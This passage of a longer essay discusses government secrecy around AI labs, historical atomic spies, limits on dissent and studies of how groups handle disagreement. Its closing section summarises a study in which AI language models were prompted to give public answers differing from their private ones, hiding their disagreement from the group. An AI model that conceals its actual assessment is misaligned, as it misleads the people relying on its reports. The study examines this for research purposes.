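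On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules that could require security clearances for lab employees who do sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at any significant findings, and limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses with commercial models. The story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The government has often required clearances for contractors but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control encryption software.

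Altman defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" on which officials were right to decide "who sees what when". On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the labs from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This leaves the question open, because an agency worried about spies would have good reason to want clearances.

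Government secrecy around the labs extends beyond encryption. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the White House's wider process for working with AI companies on safety remain confidential. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. In October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his AI task force (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

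The labs are also becoming more security-minded on their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have hired staff from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spying. After an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can see, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Such controls could protect a lab's secrets, but like the Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules, they could also keep doubters apart. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes a milder measure, vetting staff according to risk so that labs can keep recruiting from abroad.

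In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would move the core team building advanced AI, a few hundred researchers, to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028. Military importance alone does not make this inevitable. Armies depend on electricity, for example, but no government had to develop it in a secret project. The law is also an obstacle, because the 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A lab's own discoveries would normally fall outside the order unless a contract or some other arrangement brought them under government control. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception.

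No lab employee is known to have objected to the pause in code-breaking research, so the pause is a case of secrecy and not, so far, of suppressed dissent. Clearances would increase the risks for anyone who did object. For example, a cryptographer at a lab might think that the NSA is leaving hospitals exposed by keeping a weakness secret for too long. If the government had classified the finding, she could go to prison for warning the hospitals, whereas today she would mainly risk her job and a lawsuit. If officials suspended her clearance, the lab might have no other work for her, and a court would probably refuse to examine their reasons. She could lawfully take her complaint to cleared officials, some of whom might be independent of the NSA. Her foreign colleagues would probably never see the finding, because normally only US citizens can get a clearance.

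## When limits on dissent are justified, and how often dissenters were right

A cryptographer who warns hospitals about a weakness in their encryption may also reveal it to attackers. An official can therefore have good reason to restrict a warning even if it is correct.

### The case for restraint

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the information could get people killed. If a scientist's objection to a bomb includes technical details, a foreign weapons designer who reads it can copy them. Nobody can take back a published design, whereas officials can later release a memo they wrongly withheld, though perhaps too late for it to matter.

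Arguing also takes time, and in an urgent program the delay may harm other people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave this reason in March 2026 when it sped up its reviews of formal dissent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff objections to draft positions had taken 59 business days to resolve, and the agency had often missed its 135-day goal for objections to established positions. The new targets are 11 to 15 days for draft positions and 11 to 21 days for established ones. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said that many of the disputes had little bearing on safety. But employees used the procedures only about ten times a year, while the agency made thousands of decisions, so formal dissent can't have delayed much of its work.

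Elected officials can also argue that knowing how to build a weapon gives nobody the authority to decide how to use it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues on the Scientific Panel conceded this in 1945. Sean Spicer, a White House press secretary under President Trump, was blunter when diplomats objected to a travel ban in 2017: "They should either get with the program or they can go." *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, opens with that remark and argues that Congress should protect officials who bring it their disagreements about policy.

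Democratic accountability is a good reason to let a president overrule scientists but a poor reason to keep their objections from him, as the War Department did with the Szilard petition, because voters can hardly hold him responsible for rejecting advice he never received.

### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, became a British citizen in 1942 and offered his services to the Soviet Union the same year. In the confession he dictated in January 1950, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was under way. They asked for more, and he agreed. At Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he called "the worst I have done". Later, at the British laboratory at Harwell, he grew uneasy and began to "sift" what he handed over, and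 in early 1949 he stopped passing information altogether.

The National Archives notes that Klaus Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession. He received 14 years for breaking the Official Secrets Act, as the Ashburton Guardian (1950) reported at the time. Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* later wrongly gave the offence as treason. The Soviet Union was Britain's ally when he began passing it secrets. One common estimate is that he sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

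Theodore Hall was still a Harvard student when the Manhattan Project hired him at 18. He contacted a Soviet agent in 1944, while working at Los Alamos. The Associated Press's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* describes two written statements in which he explained his motives more than fifty years later. He did not admit to any specific act of espionage, but made clear that he had believed the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb too. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

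Others on the project had similar fears. Franck's committee described theirs in a report to the Secretary of War, and Joseph Rotblat resigned but kept the project's secrets. Neither Fuchs nor Hall is known to have objected to his superiors. Both hid what they were doing from the officials in charge and from the public, so nobody could weigh their reasons or correct their mistakes. In that sense they were not dissenters, however sincere they were.

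Hall's defenders can say that a second nuclear power may have deterred the first from using its weapons again. Nobody can rule this out, but Hall, at 19, decided for everyone affected, and he helped Stalin's government, which was not accountable to voters.

Vladimir Pasechnik, like Fuchs, gave his country's military secrets to a foreign government, which makes betrayal harder to define. But Pasechnik had no lawful way to object, his government was breaking a treaty it had signed, and he told Britain about the program so that someone would stop it. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union what it needed to build the same weapon. A fair test of betrayal would therefore be whether the person revealed more than the objection required, and whether the recipients were likely to correct the wrong or copy it.

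Fuchs might have come closer to passing this test if he had told the Russians, who were allies, only that the project existed, as he first intended. That would have revealed much less than explaining how the bomb worked. But the Russians wanted more, and someone who passes secrets covertly has nobody to consult about where to stop.

### What a fair limit would restrict

Officials can restrict what critics disclose, whom they tell, or when they speak. A limit on what critics disclose is fair if it covers designs, intelligence sources and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but leaves people free to say that they disagree and to describe the danger in general terms. The officials who censored the Franck Report in 1946 could defend their technical cuts on these grounds, but not their political cuts.

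Even a general description can reveal too much. Nobody could openly discuss dropping an atomic bomb in July 1945 without revealing that the United States had one. In such cases officials need to limit the audience for dissent, but it should still include someone who can change the decision and did not make it. Szilard accepted such a limit when he submitted his petition in a sealed envelope for the president.

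Limits on when people may dissent can stop them from reopening a settled question without new evidence. The NRC now checks whether it has already answered an objection, and ranks new ones by their importance to safety. This could save a lot of work, but officials may misjudge an objection's importance before anyone has examined it. For example, NASA's managers thought they already understood the damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

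A safer approach is to let anyone object and spend less time on minor cases. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes an earlier review in which the NRC's managers largely agreed on this approach. It also compares other organizations. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts formal objections only if they raise serious operational or legal concerns or identify substantial flaws in a process. At the Food and Drug Administration's center for drugs, a manager who decides against the recommendation in a dispute must explain why in writing. The War Department wrote down its reasons for withholding the Szilard petition nine months after the bombing of Hiroshima. A similar rule in 1945 would have required it to do so before the bombing.

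OpenAI's former exit agreements restricted far more than they needed to in content, audience and timing.

### Mistaken warnings

Any list of famous dissenters suffers from selection bias. Roger Boisjoly became famous because Challenger broke apart. If it had landed safely, few people outside Thiokol would have heard of his objection to the launch. Historians also have less reason to search the archives for warnings about disasters that never happened.

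Ernest Sternglass is one of the few mistaken critics whom people remember. His estimate of children's deaths from fallout was at least a hundred times Arthur Tamplin's. He also claimed that gases from nuclear power plants were killing infants, using the Dresden plant in Illinois as an example. Atomic Energy Commission staff checked his work in *Critique of "Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation"*.

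For his highest estimate of the dose, Sternglass used readings of up to 40 microroentgens an hour, taken over less than an hour directly beneath the drifting gas. He multiplied this by the number of hours in a year:

40 × 8,760 = about 350,000 microroentgens, or 350 milliroentgens

To receive that much, a person would have had to stay outdoors all year and walk around the plant as the wind changed. The Public Health Service estimated the outdoor dose at about 6 milliroentgens.

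Sternglass also pointed to a rise in infant deaths across Illinois between 1963 and 1965. AEC staff found that the rise occurred entirely among nonwhite infants in Chicago, where the plant added about 0.04 millirem a year to a natural background of at least 46. The infant death rate did more than double between 1964 and 1966 in Grundy County, where the plant stood, but the county had fewer than 500 births a year, so a few deaths could change the rate a lot. The rate fell by 31 percent in neighboring Kendall County, where the dose was at least as high.

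The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but reviewers at the Public Health Service agreed with it. The AEC also answered Sternglass with figures that other scientists could check, which was a much better response to a critic than cutting Tamplin's staff.

Fallout may still have been harmful, despite Sternglass's errors. In New Mexico, the infant death rate began rising in July 1945, the month of the first atomic test, and reached 187.8 per 1,000 births in September, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). In the downwind counties where scientists had measured fallout, the rate fell by an average of 31 percent the next year. The timing does not prove that fallout caused the deaths, though the researchers found no unusual heat or floods that might explain them.

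Official experts can raise false alarms too. In 1976 US health officials feared a deadly epidemic of swine flu and began vaccinating the public. The epidemic never came, and the government's response caused some deaths. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examine 88 cases that critics had called overregulation and count only four as false alarms, including this one. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

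These results are weaker evidence for listening to every warning than they seem. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator had acted on it. Such a count would omit most mistaken objections inside secret programs for the same reason.

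### A count that includes the forgotten cases

Measuring how often dissenters are right requires examining every objection, including the forgotten ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close when a panel reviewed all 47 formal dissents that its staff had filed since 1994. According to the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), the panel identified 16 as possibly deserving recognition and then dropped three, leaving 13, or 28 percent of the total. The panel recommended special awards for two employees whose objections had changed and improved the agency's decisions.

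The panel judged how much each objection had contributed, not whether it was correct. An employee could be right about something minor, or right about something serious that the agency still refused to accept. Five of the panel's six members were senior managers at the agency whose decisions were in dispute, although they stayed out of cases in which they had been involved. The 28 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often dissenters were right, and it comes from a regulator where most of the work was not secret.

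### What a penalty does to warnings

A program's managers might hope that penalties for dissent will discourage weak objections but not serious ones. Suppose they consider 1,000 plans, and 5 percent have a fatal flaw. Without penalties, insiders object to 80 percent of the flawed plans and 20 percent of the sound ones. With penalties, those rates fall to 40 percent and 2 percent.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
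|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans that draw an objection | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Sound plans that draw an objection | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Chance that an objection points to a fatal flaw | 40/230 = 17% | 20/39 = 51% |
| Flawed plans that draw no objection | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that a plan without objections is flawed | 10/770 = 1.3% | 30/961 = 3.1% |

These invented numbers illustrate why penalties can appear to work. Managers hear far fewer objections, and about half of those are right. But 30 of the 50 flawed plans now go ahead without a warning, and an unopposed plan is more than twice as likely to be flawed as before.

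Removing the penalties would expose 20 more flawed plans and produce 171 more false alarms, or between eight and nine for each extra flaw. This is worthwhile if checking nine sound plans does less harm than missing one fatal flaw. Delaying nine shuttle launches by a day each would have done far less harm than losing one shuttle and its crew, but in a war, nine delays might lead to more deaths than one failure.

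Managers also need time to check the objections. With penalties, they would hear only 39 objections, could check them all, and would find 20 flaws. Without penalties, they would hear 230, and if they could check only 39 of them, chosen at random, they would find about seven flaws. To find 20, they would have to check 115, unless they could quickly set aside the weakest objections. Sorting objections by importance, as the NRC now does, could solve this problem without punishing anyone.

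The example also assumes that penalties discourage mistaken critics much more than correct ones. This is plausible, because someone with strong evidence has a better chance of changing the decision and so more reason to take the risk. But if penalties halved both rates, to 40 percent and 10 percent, managers would hear 20 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. They would lose half of the useful warnings, and an objection would still have only a 17 percent chance of being right.

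Surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) show that fear can persist even where dissent is officially welcome, but they don't show whether that fear silences mainly weak objections. The NRC (2014) found that 18 percent of its staff worried that filing a formal dissent would harm their careers, and another 46 percent were unsure. Nine employees who had filed one answered a survey. All nine said management had heard their views, and six had received an award. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three-quarters of surveyed employees who had used the agency's other procedure, for objecting to draft documents, said they received poor performance reviews afterwards. Lochbaum's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) quotes a 2015 staff survey in which only 68 percent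 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

The calculation also illustrates the selection bias. If managers ignored every objection in the first column and all 50 flawed plans failed, a historian who studied only the failures would find that insiders had warned about 40 of them and might conclude that dissenters are usually right, although 190 of their 230 objections were mistaken.

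### Experiments on dissent in groups

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since the 1980s that dissent makes other people think more carefully even when the dissenter is wrong. She told *Behavioral Scientist*, in "Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making", that a single challenge to a unanimous majority "actually liberates people".

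In one experiment, Nemeth compared sincere dissent with playing devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how each participant discussed compensation in a legal case with partners whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Two partners always agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some groups, a third partner made identical arguments for a high payment, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas sincere dissent led people to consider more sides of the question.

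Lyndon Johnson may therefore have lost something when he treated his advisers' real doubts about Vietnam as a role they were playing. Assigned critics can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer to finish.

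Thinking about more sides of a question does not guarantee a better decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested decisions by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers gave each student only part of this information, so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The students could identify him reliably only by pooling what they knew.

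| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All three had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, though that result barely reached statistical significance. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and they mentioned more of the available facts. But the groups had no deadline, and the researchers had told them that one candidate was clearly the best. Managers deciding whether to launch a rocket may have little time and no assurance that more discussion will produce the right answer.

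Dissent can also fail to protect a minority. In *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, Cohen and Berryessa (2026) held seven mock trials by video, each with a trained actor on the jury who was told to dissent if everyone else agreed. Six participants first favored acquittal, and all six changed to guilty. They may have given in to pressure or been persuaded by the evidence. The study was small and had no comparison juries without an actor.

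Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied silence more directly, using teams of AI language models. They asked each model for a public answer and a private one, and counted how often it sided with the majority in public after disagreeing in private. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over the group only if this rate stays below a critical value:

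c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ measures how strongly open disagreement moves the group toward the right answer, and a is the chance that a member who publicly goes along with the majority view comes to believe it. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical value is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 percent. If members hide their disagreement more often than that, a small correct minority shrinks until it disappears.

Discussion brought almost no improvement when the researchers forced the AI models to hide every disagreement. Forcing them to speak openly helped only one of the four models tested, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private. The models had no jobs or clearances to lose, so the experiment cannot show how strongly the threat of losing them would silence people.
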